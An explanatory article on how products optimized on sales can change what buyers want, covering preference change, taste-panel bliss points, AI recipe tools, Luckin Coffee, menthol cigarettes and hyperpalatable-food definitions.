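# Optimizing physical products on purchase data when the product changes what buyers want

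## When a product changes the people whose purchases judge it

Manufacturers of food, drink and other everyday goods make several versions of a product, compare their sales, keep the best seller and base the next round of changes on it. This works well enough for many goods, since someone who buys a stapler wants much the same from staplers afterwards. But other goods change the people who use them. A drinker gets used to a bitter taste, and a smoker becomes dependent on nicotine. Later sales of such a product depend partly on what earlier sales did to the buyers, so a company that scores the product by its sales is partly measuring the product's past effects. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have each studied parts of this problem, and AI researchers face a version of it when software is scored by people whose preferences it can change.

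### The loop and its parts

Suppose a drinks company tests two recipes for canned coffee. Recipe A sells 1,000 cans every month. Recipe B sells 900 cans in the first month and 5% more in each month after that. A is ahead after one month, but after six months B has sold about 6,120 cans to A's 6,000. If the company chooses at that point, it drops A and tests variants of B, partly on people who have been drinking B for half a year.

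This is a *closed loop*, a process in which sales of a product determine its next version, whose sales determine the version after that. The count of cans is the *purchase signal*, which is any record of buying that a company uses to score a product, such as first purchases, repeat purchases or market share. The *optimizer* is the person, company procedure or algorithm that selects among the versions by score. A rule that keeps the better seller is enough to produce a coffee that people come to want more of, even if nobody at the company intended to make one. The *horizon* is the length of time over which the optimizer counts results, and in this example it alone determines which recipe survives. Even with a short horizon, the score can reflect some after-effects. If half the people in a one-month test have already drunk B for a year, their purchases during the test will reflect any effect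 B has had on them.

B's growth might also have nothing to do with drinking it. Advertising and discounts both raise demand, even among people who have never opened a can. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* (Oosterlinck and Segers, 2026) makes a similar distinction among nine properties that might explain the appeal of ultra-processed food, meaning industrial food made largely from extracted ingredients and additives. Four act mainly while a person is eating: engineered palatability, a soft texture that allows fast eating, high energy density and sensory variety. The other five (convenience, low cost, marketing, availability and long shelf life) act mainly before and between meals. Those five can matter a good deal. Dhar and Baylis, cited in the paper, used Quebec's ban on fast-food advertising as a natural experiment and found a 13% lower propensity to buy.

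The effects of consuming a product are separate from the effects of its advertising and price, though the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. A discount may lead someone to try a product, but any change the product then causes in them is an effect of consumption. One rough check is to stop the advertising, restore the old price and see whether the people they attracted return to their earlier level of buying. If they don't, consumption has probably had a lasting effect, although people can also remember an advertisement long after it stops running.

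### Changed tastes and discovered ones

*Preference change* means a change in what a person would choose that new information, prices or income do not explain. The definition excludes the effects of new information because many apparent changes of taste are changes of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe fluoride prevents cavities. If they stop believing this, they may well switch brands, even though they care about their teeth as much as before.

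Some economists have doubted that any real preference change remains once cases like this are excluded. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, together with changes in prices and income, could explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely stopped discussing preference change as a result. The encyclopedia's entry rejects their view, partly because people notice that they no longer enjoy what they enjoyed as children, and it would be odd to say that only their beliefs about those pleasures changed. It also argues that self-restraint is hard to make sense of in someone whose appetites cannot change. Neither argument shows how common real preference change is among shoppers, but they are reason enough not to rule it out by definition.

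*Preference discovery* is finding out by trying something that one likes or dislikes it. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, put this into a small model. The enjoyment $u_t$ that a consumer gets on occasion $t$ is

$$u_t = \alpha + \mathbf{x}_t'\boldsymbol{\beta} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ lists how much of each good or ingredient she consumed, $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ holds her true taste for each of them, $\alpha$ is a known baseline and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. She does not know $\boldsymbol{\beta}$. She works from an estimate, $\hat{\boldsymbol{\beta}}_t$, which she revises after each experience, and her buying follows the estimate. In discovery $\hat{\boldsymbol{\beta}}_t$ moves while $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ stays put. The model has no room for preference change, which would be a movement in $\boldsymbol{\beta}$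 itself. A company sees neither quantity, only the purchases.

Discovery is often harmless, but a seller can influence it. Suppose a drinker values the sweetness in a can at 5 and the coffee in it at 1, when her true tastes are 3 and 3. She expects 6 from the can and, noise aside, gets 6, so she has no reason to correct either number, and her mistake can last as long as the recipe does. Della Lena and colleagues prove more generally that a provider who knows a consumer's errors can design bundles that sell steadily and from which the consumer learns nothing. Consumers learn the most when goods are offered one at a time. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) reach a related result that doesn't require a seller to exploit these errors. Trying something new means giving up something familiar, so people stop experimenting, and their choices become stable,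 though not necessarily on what they would like best. Steady buying is therefore weak evidence that discovery has finished.

### Liking and wanting

Two more terms come from neuroscience. *Liking* is the pleasure a person gets from consuming something. *Wanting* is the pull towards consuming it, and it can rise or fall separately from liking. In the 1980s most brain researchers assumed that the two went together, with the chemical messenger dopamine producing the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Researchers gave up that assumption only gradually over the following decades, and some still hold it.

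Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, shared that assumption until their own experiments contradicted it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes those experiments. They measured pleasure in rats by facial expression, because rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If dopamine caused pleasure, removing it should have dulled the response to sugar. They destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, and the rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing any other reward of their own accord. Yet the rats still licked their lips as usual when a sweet solution was put into their mouths, which showed that they still liked sugar even though they no longer wanted it. The expressions weren't just a leftover reflex, because the rats could still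 learn to dislike the taste after aversion training.

Berridge and Robinson proposed in 1989 that dopamine drives wanting, and their 1993 theory of addiction builds on that idea. It holds that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-responsive to cues for the drug, so wanting increases while liking stays flat or falls. Evidence from patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, fits the distinction between wanting and liking. They gave normal pleasure ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such rewards. The addiction theory covers only compulsive use, which affects a minority of users. Robinson and Berridge report that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. Whether any food affects wanting in a similar way is a separate and disputed question.

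"Wanting" in this sense also differs from having a goal. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, a 2023 paper, separates the ordinary desire that a person could state ("I want to give up coffee") from the urge that a cue triggers. A person can have both at the same time, even when they conflict.

### Four buyers with the same sales record

Four people buy recipe B, and each buys more of it every month.

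The *discoverer* had never tried canned coffee but would have liked it all along, and needs a few months to be sure because both the cans and the mornings vary. The *acquirer* found the first cans unpleasantly bitter but kept drinking them in company, and now enjoys the taste and is glad to have acquired it. The *dependent buyer* enjoys each can no more than at the start, but feels a stronger urge to have the next one and wants to stop. The *routine buyer* used to buy a can at a station kiosk on Mondays and now buys one every workday, but doesn't like it any more or less than before.

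An economist who infers preferences from choices alone, the approach known as revealed preference, would credit all four with the same growing preference for B. Telling them apart takes observations of another kind. In idealized form, they would respond to five checks like this:

| Check | Discoverer | Acquirer | Dependent buyer | Routine buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the first can | High | Low | Varies | Varies |
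| Enjoyment now, against the first can | About the same | Higher | Same or lower | About the same |
| A good decaffeinated version replaces the can | Keeps drinking | Keeps drinking | Looks for caffeine elsewhere | Keeps buying |
| The kiosk closes | Finds another shop | Finds another shop | Finds another shop | Mostly stops |
| Someone offers an easy way to stop | Declines | Declines | Accepts | Doesn't much mind |

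The first two checks depend on timing. Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, use sushi as their example of discovery: someone who had no wish to eat raw fish finds the first bite delicious. An acquired taste takes repetition, which they suggest could work in several ways: people tend to like things more as they encounter them more often, they stop noticing an unpleasant smell or bitterness, and they come to enjoy a flavour that reliably precedes a good feeling, as coffee's flavour precedes the caffeine. To tell whether buyers discovered a taste or acquired it, a company would need ratings from the first can, which hardly any sales record includes. Even then, a slow rise in enjoyment would not quite prove that the taste was acquired. Novice skiers are mostly frightened and frustrated, but Chapman and Gneezy count their later pleasure as the discovery of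 a preference they already had and needed skill to reach. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, and its distinction between discovering and acquiring a taste looks partly like a choice of words.

The decaffeinated can is also their idea. Someone who enjoys coffee for its own sake should be happy drinking good decaf with nobody watching. Their more general test is whether the person would press a magic button that delivers the outcome without the activity. Someone who would press it drinks for the effect, but that doesn't make them dependent, since plenty of people drink coffee for the caffeine and are content to. A dependent buyer wants to stop and fails to, or, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prefers not to have the preference.

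What people buy can differ greatly from what they want, as it does with cigarettes. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, a report for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimate that 67.7% of the country's 28.8 million adult smokers wanted to quit in 2022. About half (53.3%) had tried in the past year, and 8.8% had recently succeeded. Heavier use can even go with a stronger wish to quit. Heshmati, Mullen and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns of e-cigarette use and interest in cessation among current users*, surveyed 757 people in Ontario who vaped. They found that 41.3% were interested in quitting, with more interest among those who vaped more often, so a company ranking these customers by consumption would have put many of those most interested in quitting near the top. A majority of the sample had no interest in quitting, and the researchers recruited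 through social media advertisements, so the percentage may not hold for vapers in general.

Asking people is not a complete test either. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose and another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A survey would have missed this difference, so it is safer to compare what people say with what they do when offered a way to stop using the product.

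The best evidence on routine buyers comes from an experiment with stale popcorn. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. People liked the stale popcorn less, even if they were habitual eaters (an average of 2.7 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale). Those who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema ate about 30 percentage points less of a stale box than of a fresh one. Those with a strong habit ate about 63% of the box either way; their estimated gap of 10 points was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Another 60 people were given popcorn while watching music videos in a meeting room, and there even those with a strong habit ate less of the stale popcorn. At the cinema, the setting apparently influenced strong-habit eaters more than the taste did.

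De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, objects that the habitual eaters may have had a different goal. Perhaps they wanted popcorn to complete the experience of seeing a film, and bad popcorn did that nearly as well as good. This would also explain the results in the meeting room, where there was no film. It explains less well a second experiment by Neal and colleagues, in which everyone sat in a cinema but some had to eat with their non-dominant hand. Among those people, the strong-habit eaters went back to eating according to freshness, though they were still watching a film. Both habits and goals may well be involved, and *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength*, a 2026 trial report, considers a strict split between the two unlikely in humans. Under either explanation, a company with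 a kiosk at the station can move the kiosk or let the coffee get worse, and see who keeps buying. Interviews would probably mislead the company, because people may not recognize their own habits. When Neal and colleagues asked 22 people in a pilot test why they ate popcorn at the cinema, 17 said that it tastes good.

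## How companies adjust products according to what sells

The canned-coffee company chooses its recipe based on sales alone. In most of the cases that real companies have described, sales figures affect the recipe only through people's judgment or a statistical model. Tasters rate some samples, a developer picks one, and the company learns from sales months later whether the choice was good. The details of each company's procedure matter because a product can gain more from changing what its buyers want when sales have more influence over the recipe.

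### Taste panels and the bliss point

A taste panel is a group of people who try several versions of a product and rate them, usually before anyone can buy it. Howard Moskowitz, an American food scientist and market researcher, helped turn panels into a design tool from the 1970s on. In Retro Report's short video interview *Bliss Point*, he says he began by giving people about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and asking how sweet each one was and how much they liked it. As the sugar increased, liking rose to a peak and then fell. He calls this peak the *bliss point*.

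For *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards* (2026), researchers ran a test of this kind on 100 people. These were the average ratings, with negative numbers for dislike:

| Sugar (grams per litre) | 72 "sweet-dislikers" | 28 "sweet-likers" | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 8.3 | −7.6 | 3.8 |
| 34 | 9.4 | −5.9 | 5.1 |
| 72 | 15.3 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| 144 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 13.5 |
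| 284 | −16.4 | 51.1 | 2.5 |

To find the peak, a developer fits a curve to the ratings. Each solution has about twice as much sugar as the one before it, so let $x$ be the number of doublings above or below 72 grams. The parabola that best fits the last column is

$$L(x) = 12.8 + 0.58x - 2.48x^2$$

where $L$ is the predicted liking. Its slope, $0.58 - 4.96x$, is zero when $x$ is about 0.12, or 78 grams of sugar per litre. That is the bliss point of the whole panel, although nobody in the panel tasted that solution. The fit is rough (the curve misses one of the five averages by almost five points), and a real study would test more strengths near the peak.

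A drink with 78 grams suits the larger group, whose own peak is close by, but not the other 28 people, who like sugar water better the sweeter it gets. The best single solution in the table has an average rating of 14.4, but giving each group its favourite would raise the average to 25.3. Moskowitz says that real foods also have several groups of bliss points rather than one, and he credits this approach with the growth of the Prego range of pasta sauces to 37 varieties. The size of the groups depends on how researchers sort people. The 2026 experiment sorted them by their rating of the strongest solution, so the groups were bound to differ in how they rated it. In *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*, half of 146 people had a peak in the middle, 31.5% liked strong solutions and 18.5% disliked them.

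Most products have several ingredients, and the best amount of sugar may depend on the amount of coffee or fat. *Response surface methods* deal with this by fitting one equation to ratings of many systematically varied samples:

$$L = b_0 + \sum_i b_i x_i + \sum_i b_{ii} x_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij} x_i x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the amount of ingredient $i$. The squared terms let liking rise to a peak and then fall, and the last group of terms lets the amount of one ingredient change the best amount of another. With three ingredients the equation has ten coefficients, so the developer needs at least ten different samples. The developer then looks for the highest point on the surface, often within a limit on cost or salt.

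*Maximizing overall liking results in a superior product* compared choosing a coffee drink recipe to maximize tasters' liking with choosing one to minimize their dissatisfaction with attributes such as sweetness and thickness. The recipes were based on ratings from 388 people, who each tried four of 20 drinks made from coffee extract, milk, sugar and water. Maximizing liking gave the better product.

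Such a panel scores liking at a single sitting. Sales data arrive only after the launch, and managers decide which peak formulation to launch, if any. Moskowitz denies that the bliss point makes food addictive, and says it "just makes it delicious". His method can't test this, because it measures how much people enjoy a sample and doesn't check whether they later want it more. Panels could also create a slow feedback loop without any sales figures. If people who drink a sweet coffee every day came to prefer it sweeter, liking in a later panel that included them would peak at a higher sweetness, and the company would add sugar.

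### Software that proposes recipes

Much of the AI that food companies now use for recipes does the same job faster. In *How AI Is Reshaping Product Development*, a column for the Institute of Food Technologists, Shalima Sreenath describes it as largely older statistical methods, such as response surfaces, rebranded and reinforced with more data and computing power.

Mondelez, which makes Oreo and Chips Ahoy cookies, started developing its recipe tool in 2019. According to Gizmodo's *Oreo Maker Says It's Using AI to Create New Snacks*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the company's food scientists specify the flavour, aroma and appearance of a snack, down to the number of chocolate chips. The tool looks for a matching recipe, taking into account ingredient cost, nutrition and environmental impact. People still taste the results and can reject them. Mondelez says that new recipes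 reach production trials four to five times faster than they did by trial and error.

An early version of the tool, which had less data, proposed cookies with far too much baking soda because baking soda is very cheap. The developers had probably fitted the model to normal cookies, so it had no bad ratings for a cookie with ten times the usual amount, and the savings on ingredients raised the score. Anyone who took a bite would have noticed this scoring error. Preference change is harder to catch. If people enjoy a cookie today and crave it more after a year of eating it, the cookie still passes the taste test, because the tasters' ratings are correct on the day they give them.

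In Gizmodo's account, sales affect the Mondelez tool only through the people who choose the targets, and the account doesn't mention any attempt to measure changes in customers' tastes. In other systems, the target may or may not change as customers' tastes do. NotCo, a Chilean company, uses a model to find plant ingredients that reproduce the taste and texture of animal products. Drinking NotMilk doesn't change what cow's milk is like, so NotCo can't get a better match by changing drinkers' tastes unless it measures the match by asking them. The spice company McCormick and IBM trained their system partly on past formulas and consumer feedback. If some of that feedback comes from people who have eaten McCormick's seasonings for years, their earlier purchases have a small influence on the next seasoning.

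IFT's *Artificial Intelligence Tools Get Smarter* describes two firms that sell such software to food companies. One is Turing Labs, whose strategist Miriam Ueberall tested its algorithm in her previous job at a manufacturer. She gave the algorithm and her developers the same brief and data, and after a few weeks the algorithm had reached its result more efficiently and just as accurately. The other is Tastewise, which predicts how combinations of ingredients will affect taste, texture and appeal. It also tracks demand through social media, recipes and restaurant menus, and in 2025 it found the word "crunchy" on 23.79% of menus. These sources partly reflect what the industry already sells. If many companies respond by making crunchier snacks, Tastewise will probably find more crunchiness in its next count, whether or not anyone likes it more than before. This feedback loop would run through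 the whole market, and no single company would see it in its own figures.

People make the final decisions in all of these cases. The software mainly shortens each round of development. Alon Chen, who runs Tastewise, estimates that a conventional development cycle takes 12 to 18 months. A company that shortens it can go through more rounds of selection with the same customers.

### Coca-Cola's record of pours

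Coca-Cola's Freestyle machine is a self-service dispenser that lets customers mix their own drinks on a touch screen. Each machine sends the company a record of what people pour. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2016) reported that Coca-Cola introduced the machines in 2009 and by October 2016 had 40,000 of them in North America, offering more than 150 flavours and pouring about 14 million drinks a day. In 2022 the trade publication Food Dive reported more than 50,000 machines and more than 11 million drinks a day. By these figures, daily drinks per machine fell from about 350 to about 220. Neither report explains the fall, which may reflect a change in how the company counted.

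Sprite with cherry flavour was one of the most popular mixtures, so Coca-Cola began to sell Sprite Cherry in bottles and cans in 2017. By late 2022 it had launched two more drinks in this way, Coke with Cherry Vanilla and Coke with Orange Vanilla, and had announced a fourth.

Coca-Cola's measure here is the number of pours, which is close to a purchase signal but not identical. Someone who has paid for a cup can usually try any flavour at no extra cost, and Felicia Hale, a Coca-Cola vice president who works on Freestyle, told Food Dive that customers at the machine are "almost looking for what's new and different". A high count may therefore include many people trying a flavour once. All three packaged drinks were still on sale in 2022, which is better than one-time trials would suggest, although Coca-Cola's advertising and shelf space may have helped.

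This loop is slow, and people control it. The first packaged drink came eight years after the first machine, and new ones have followed every few years. The company chooses which popular mixtures to bottle. Charlie Higgs, an analyst at the research firm Redburn, thought Freestyle was unlikely ever to become a major tool for creating products. Food Dive lists the data collected as each drink's popularity, the time of day and the location. From these, the company could see that cherry Sprite was becoming more popular, but it would need a record of each person's drinks over many visits to tell whether the same people had come to like it more.

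### Luckin Coffee's hundred recipes a year

Sales have a more direct influence at Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain with more than 10,000 shops. Lu and Zhang report in *Big data drives bubble tea boom in China* that its developers tried 113 recipes in 2021 and 140 in 2022 and made quick changes based on sales. The company also judges its research department mainly by sales. Zhou Weiming, who works in that department, told them that new drinks bring in better data and the data lead to more new drinks. His description is close to the definition of a closed loop.

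The Low Down, a publication of the consultancy Momentum Works, also gives the number 140 for 2022, but as the number of drinks Luckin launched. It reports more than 119 launches in 2024. Luckin's customers do most of the selecting if it launches 140 drinks, but its own tasters do if it tries 140 recipes and launches a few.

The Low Down follows one drink, the Cheese Latte, from start to finish. Luckin ran 17 rounds of internal tests over seven months, including a trial in four cities alongside competing drink ideas, which the company calls "horse racing". Some descriptions of Chinese companies use the phrase for rival teams, but Zhou says that Luckin's teams work together. The Cheese Latte went on sale nationally on 10 October 2022 and sold 1.31 million cups that day and 6.59 million in its first week. Sales averaged about 880,000 cups a day over the other six days, a third less than on the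 first.

Human judgement also shaped Luckin's Cheese Latte, although The Low Down describes data as outweighing it at the company. By the same account, Luckin's leaders gave the drink special attention and resources from the start, and the company chose the launch date for strategic reasons. Managers could presumably have stopped the drink at any point in the seven months. Momentum Works sells a report on Luckin, so it has a reason to make the system sound impressive.

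Neither account mentions any check on whether Luckin's drinks change what its customers want, and one could not tell from its best-known sales figures. In 2023 the company said it had sold 5.4 million cups of a latte containing liquor in one day, though Lu and Zhang remark that the second day got much less publicity. Most first-day buyers have never had the drink before, so the count reflects novelty, price and advertising. Changes in preference could raise sales only if Luckin kept adjusting the same drink for months, by which time many of its buyers would be regulars.

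### Menthol in cigarettes

The food companies don't seem to have looked into whether their products changed buyers' preferences. Tobacco companies wrote about such changes in internal documents, many of which later became public. Menthol, the compound that gives mint its coolness, masks the harshness of cigarette smoke, and manufacturers can adjust the amount. In a 1986 company document, the writer noted that the three major menthol brands, Salem, Kool and Newport, had all won over younger adult smokers with a low-menthol product. But "as smokers acclimate to menthol, their demand for menthol increases over time", the writer went on, and brands that respond to this "invariably increase menthol levels". *Marketing of menthol cigarettes and consumer perceptions* (Rising and Alexander, 2011) quotes this passage and another from 1987. The writer of the 1987 passage observed that beginners usually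 reject a moderate to high menthol taste that established menthol smokers find quite acceptable.

A menthol cigarette brand faces a conflict that the canned-coffee company didn't, because experienced smokers like more menthol than beginners do. If the company judges the brand by sales to existing customers, it adds menthol, which puts beginners off, and the brand gradually becomes one for older smokers. If it judges the brand by new customers, it keeps the menthol low and loses experienced smokers to stronger brands. Selling two versions avoids the choice. In 2000 Marlboro introduced Marlboro Milds, which had less menthol, and raised the level in Marlboro Menthol, which older smokers favoured.

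That example comes from a 2008 study by Jennifer Kreslake and colleagues at the Harvard School of Public Health. According to Harvard Gazette's *Young smokers recruited with menthol, study finds* (2008), they read company documents, measured the menthol in American brands and compared both with market research and a national survey. Of the brands they tested, Marlboro Milds and Newport had the least menthol and had gained the most market share among young adults. In the survey, 43.8% of smokers aged 12 to 17 used menthol cigarettes, compared with 30.6% of those over 35.

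The documents show that companies studied how menthol levels affected sales to particular groups and knew that beginners preferred less. *Menthol and initiation of cigarette smoking* quotes one document whose writer noted that first-time smokers generally react badly and that "a low level of menthol" can help. Someone at Brown and Williamson wrote in a memo that Kool might have too much menthol for new smokers and described what a successful "starter" cigarette would need.

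Researchers have had to infer the purpose of later changes. Kreslake's team found that between 2000 and 2007 companies introduced two low-menthol brands, lowered the menthol level in two existing brands and raised it in one. They concluded that the industry had introduced new brands to gain market share, particularly among adolescents and young adults. Rising, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Alexander report the same changes but present the motive as other researchers' interpretation. Pacific Standard's *Mmmmm — Tastes Good Like a Cigarette is Engineered To* reports that Altria, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard denied manipulating menthol levels. Lorillard added that its target level for Newport had not changed since 2000. This may well be true, but Newport was already among the mildest brands, so it could attract beginners without any change.

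The 1986 writer asserted that smokers' tastes changed, and a company with a great deal of money at stake had good reason to get this right. But the evidence in the published reviews is mostly a difference between younger and older smokers. The same difference would appear if nobody's taste changed and the people who disliked strong menthol gave up menthol cigarettes sooner. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same smokers and record the menthol level they preferred each year. Villanti, Collins and colleagues (2017), in *Menthol cigarettes and the public health standard*, review a survey that followed people aged 16 to 24. After two years, 85% of the menthol smokers still smoked menthol cigarettes, and 93% of the other smokers still smoked non-menthol ones. People evidently tend to stay with the kind of cigarette they have, but the survey doesn't show whether menthol smokers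 came to want more menthol.

A mild menthol cigarette that gets someone past an unpleasant first experience can lead to nicotine dependence, and the smoker then keeps buying the brand even if their taste for menthol never changes. Menthol sales in the United States held steady from 2000 to 2005, while total pack sales fell by 22%. A company that looked only at these figures would have kept the menthol, regardless of what caused them.

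The feedback loop between product changes and sales took years, and for a long time only the companies could interrupt it. In 2008 no American regulator had authority over menthol in cigarettes. The Tobacco Control Act then banned fruit and candy flavours but not menthol, though Villanti and colleagues note that it gave the FDA the power to ban menthol later.

### From cigarettes to packaged food

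Philip Morris bought General Foods in 1985 and combined it with Kraft, and R.J. Reynolds owned Nabisco. Researchers have used the companies' documents to trace what passed between the tobacco and food businesses. *Tobacco Industry Contributions to the Development of Ultraprocessed Food* (Schmidt, 2026) traces the history of Lunchables, boxed children's meals with processed meat and cheese in separate compartments. Schmidt found that a key reason for buying food companies was to share research between tobacco and food. Philip Morris used what it called "consumer-driven product development", which meant optimizing a product for pleasure and appeal. It also reused its strategy for filtered Marlboro cigarettes, offering a "better-for-you" version, Low-Fat Lunchables, to keep customers who were worried about childhood obesity.

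The artificial fats in the low-fat version tasted bad. *How Big Tobacco Helped Shape the Design of Ultra-Processed Foods* (Colliver, 2026) describes how the food designers turned to the company's experts on nicotine and flavour, and recorded people's brain waves during taste tests. These tests measured people's response to flavour at the moment of tasting, so they might show that a low-fat cheese tasted right, but not whether children who ate it for a year came to want more of it.

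Tera Fazzino, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, and her colleagues studied the tobacco companies' food businesses outside the United States. Lynch (2026), in *US tobacco firms used cigarette-selling tactics to globally market ultraprocessed foods*, reports that they traced two designs from cigarettes to food. "King size" cigarettes were longer, and Fazzino says the companies introduced them to get people to smoke on more occasions. King-size drinks and cookies followed. Light and low-fat foods were the counterpart of "light" and low-tar cigarettes. In Nutrition Insight's *Ultra-processed food marketing follows tobacco playbook, researchers argue*, Fazzino says the "stated goal" of the light foods was to keep customers who would otherwise have stopped buying because of health concerns. Both designs were meant to increase repeat purchases, which a company can do by selling a bigger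 package or reassuring a worried buyer, without changing anyone's tastes.

Schmidt goes further, calling the processing and flavour additives typical of ultra-processed food "cigarette technology". Michigan Public's *Big tobacco hooked us on ultra-processed foods* (2026) reports her finding that Philip Morris used the flavour technology behind lower-nicotine cigarettes to make lower-fat cheeses and meats more palatable. The low-fat products are good evidence that technology moved from tobacco to food. But food companies had been optimizing recipes on consumer ratings since the 1970s, and Lunchables, launched in 1988, was already in development when Philip Morris took over in 1985, so some of what looks like a tobacco method may be market research that both industries used. Schmidt is an expert witness for plaintiffs in lawsuits over infant formula, though that does not affect what the documents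 contain.

Fazzino had earlier found that foods were more likely to be hyperpalatable when tobacco companies owned the brands. The companies sold their food businesses between 2001 and 2007, and she thinks other manufacturers probably adopted their methods. She hypothesizes that the food supply would otherwise look quite different today. Testing this would require evidence from inside those other manufacturers, which have mostly kept their product research secret. Rocco Renaldi of the International Food and Beverage Alliance, an industry body, calls the comparison with tobacco "misleading and unhelpful", because no level of smoking is safe while some ultra-processed foods have a useful place in people's diets. His objection is about how harmful the products are and mostly doesn't address the history of how companies designed them.

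## Hyperpalatable food and what its definition measures

Fazzino's finding about tobacco-owned brands depends on a definition of *hyperpalatable food* that she had helped to write a few years earlier. Until then, researchers had used the word for fast food, sweets, fried snacks or whatever else they thought people found hard to stop eating. Fazzino, Rohde and Sullivan (2019), in *Hyper-Palatable Foods*, replaced these descriptions with numbers that anyone can work out from a nutrition label. A solid food is hyperpalatable if it passes both thresholds in at least one of three pairs:

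- Fat and sodium: fat supplies more than 25% of the calories, and sodium makes up at least 0.30% of the weight.
- Fat and sugar: fat supplies more than 20% of the calories, and so does sugar.
- Carbohydrate and sodium: carbohydrate other than sugar and fibre supplies more than 40% of the calories, and sodium makes up at least 0.20% of the weight.

To find these thresholds, the team screened 2,963 studies and kept 14 articles that named a range of hyperpalatable foods. Removing drinks and duplicates left 75 foods, including bacon, pizza, ice cream and crackers. Two researchers separately plotted the nutrients in these foods, looked for groups with similar contents and used the lowest values in each group as thresholds. Their results were nearly the same. The three pairs of thresholds cover 70 of the 75 foods. The other five (jam, gummy bears, liquorice, hard candy and fruit snacks) have plenty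 of sugar but too little fat.

The thresholds describe what foods reputed to be hyperpalatable have in common, and the study included no taste tests. Fazzino and her colleagues had reasons to expect combinations of nutrients to matter. Small experiments had found that fat and salt together can raise consumption by up to 30%, and a brain-imaging study had found that fat combined with carbohydrate activates reward circuits more than either does alone. They also suspected that such combinations weaken *sensory-specific satiety*, the normal decline in a food's pleasantness as a person eats it. They called their thresholds a starting point for research.

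### Crackers and an omelette

Suppose a packet of cheese crackers has this label, which is invented but typical: a 30-gram serving has 150 kcal, 8 g of fat, 230 mg of sodium and 17 g of carbohydrate, of which 1 g is fibre and none is sugar. A gram of fat has 9 kcal and a gram of carbohydrate has 4, so the shares are

$$\text{fat: } \frac{8 \times 9}{150} = 48\% \qquad \text{carbohydrate: } \frac{(17-1) \times 4}{150} = 43\% \qquad \text{sodium: } \frac{0.23}{30} = 0.77\%$$

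The crackers qualify twice, through fat and sodium and through carbohydrate and sodium.

Now take an omelette made at home from two eggs, 10 g of unsalted butter and 1 g of salt. With typical values for the ingredients, it weighs 111 g and has 215 kcal, 17.6 g of fat and 0.53 g of sodium:

$$\text{fat: } \frac{17.6 \times 9}{215} = 74\% \qquad \text{sodium: } \frac{0.53}{111} = 0.48\%$$

The omelette is hyperpalatable too, but about half a gram of salt is enough to make it so. Without the salt, sodium would be 0.13% of its weight and it wouldn't qualify.

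When Fazzino and colleagues applied the thresholds to 7,757 foods in a US Department of Agriculture database, 62% qualified, most of them by meeting the thresholds for fat and sodium. Preparation often determined whether a food qualified, as it does with the omelette. Of 478 basic items such as chicken legs, 81% met the definition when cooked in at least one of the listed ways. Among foods labelled as reduced in fat or calories, 80% met it. The 62% is a share of database entries, and the database lists a chicken leg cooked in butter separately from one cooked in oil, so the figure doesn't show how much hyperpalatable food Americans buy or eat.

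The definition also produces some odd results. Raw chives and arugula qualify as hyperpalatable based on their fat and sugar, because they have so few calories that traces of each make up a large share of the total. Six hamburgers narrowly missed the sodium threshold.

### Hyperpalatable and ultra-processed food

Hyperpalatability depends only on a food's nutrients. The Nova classification, which Carlos Monteiro developed with colleagues at the University of São Paulo, instead sorts foods by how and why they are processed, and ultra-processed food is its fourth group. A salted omelette is therefore hyperpalatable but not ultra-processed, while gummy bears are the opposite.

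Most hyperpalatable products in shops are ultra-processed. *Nutrients or processing?*, an analysis of 2,665 foods from a British diet survey, found that 46.8% were hyperpalatable and that about four in five of those were ultra-processed. *The prevalence and co-occurrence of emulsifiers, thickeners and stabilizers in food products* found that 58% of 41,899 products in Norway were hyperpalatable. *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data* (Jun, Knowles and Fazzino, 2025) compared foods from 17 countries and found that those from most of the European countries were less likely to be hyperpalatable than American foods.

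Because the two categories overlap so much, a researcher who gives people more ultra-processed food usually gives them more hyperpalatable food too. If those people then eat more, either kind of food could be the reason.

### Brands that tobacco companies owned

Fazzino, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system*, used industry documents to identify food brands owned by tobacco companies. They applied the 2019 thresholds to 105 foods from those brands and 587 other foods, all from 1988 to 2001. The tobacco-owned foods were 29% more likely to meet the hyperpalatable criteria for fat and sodium, and 80% more likely to meet those for carbohydrate and sodium.

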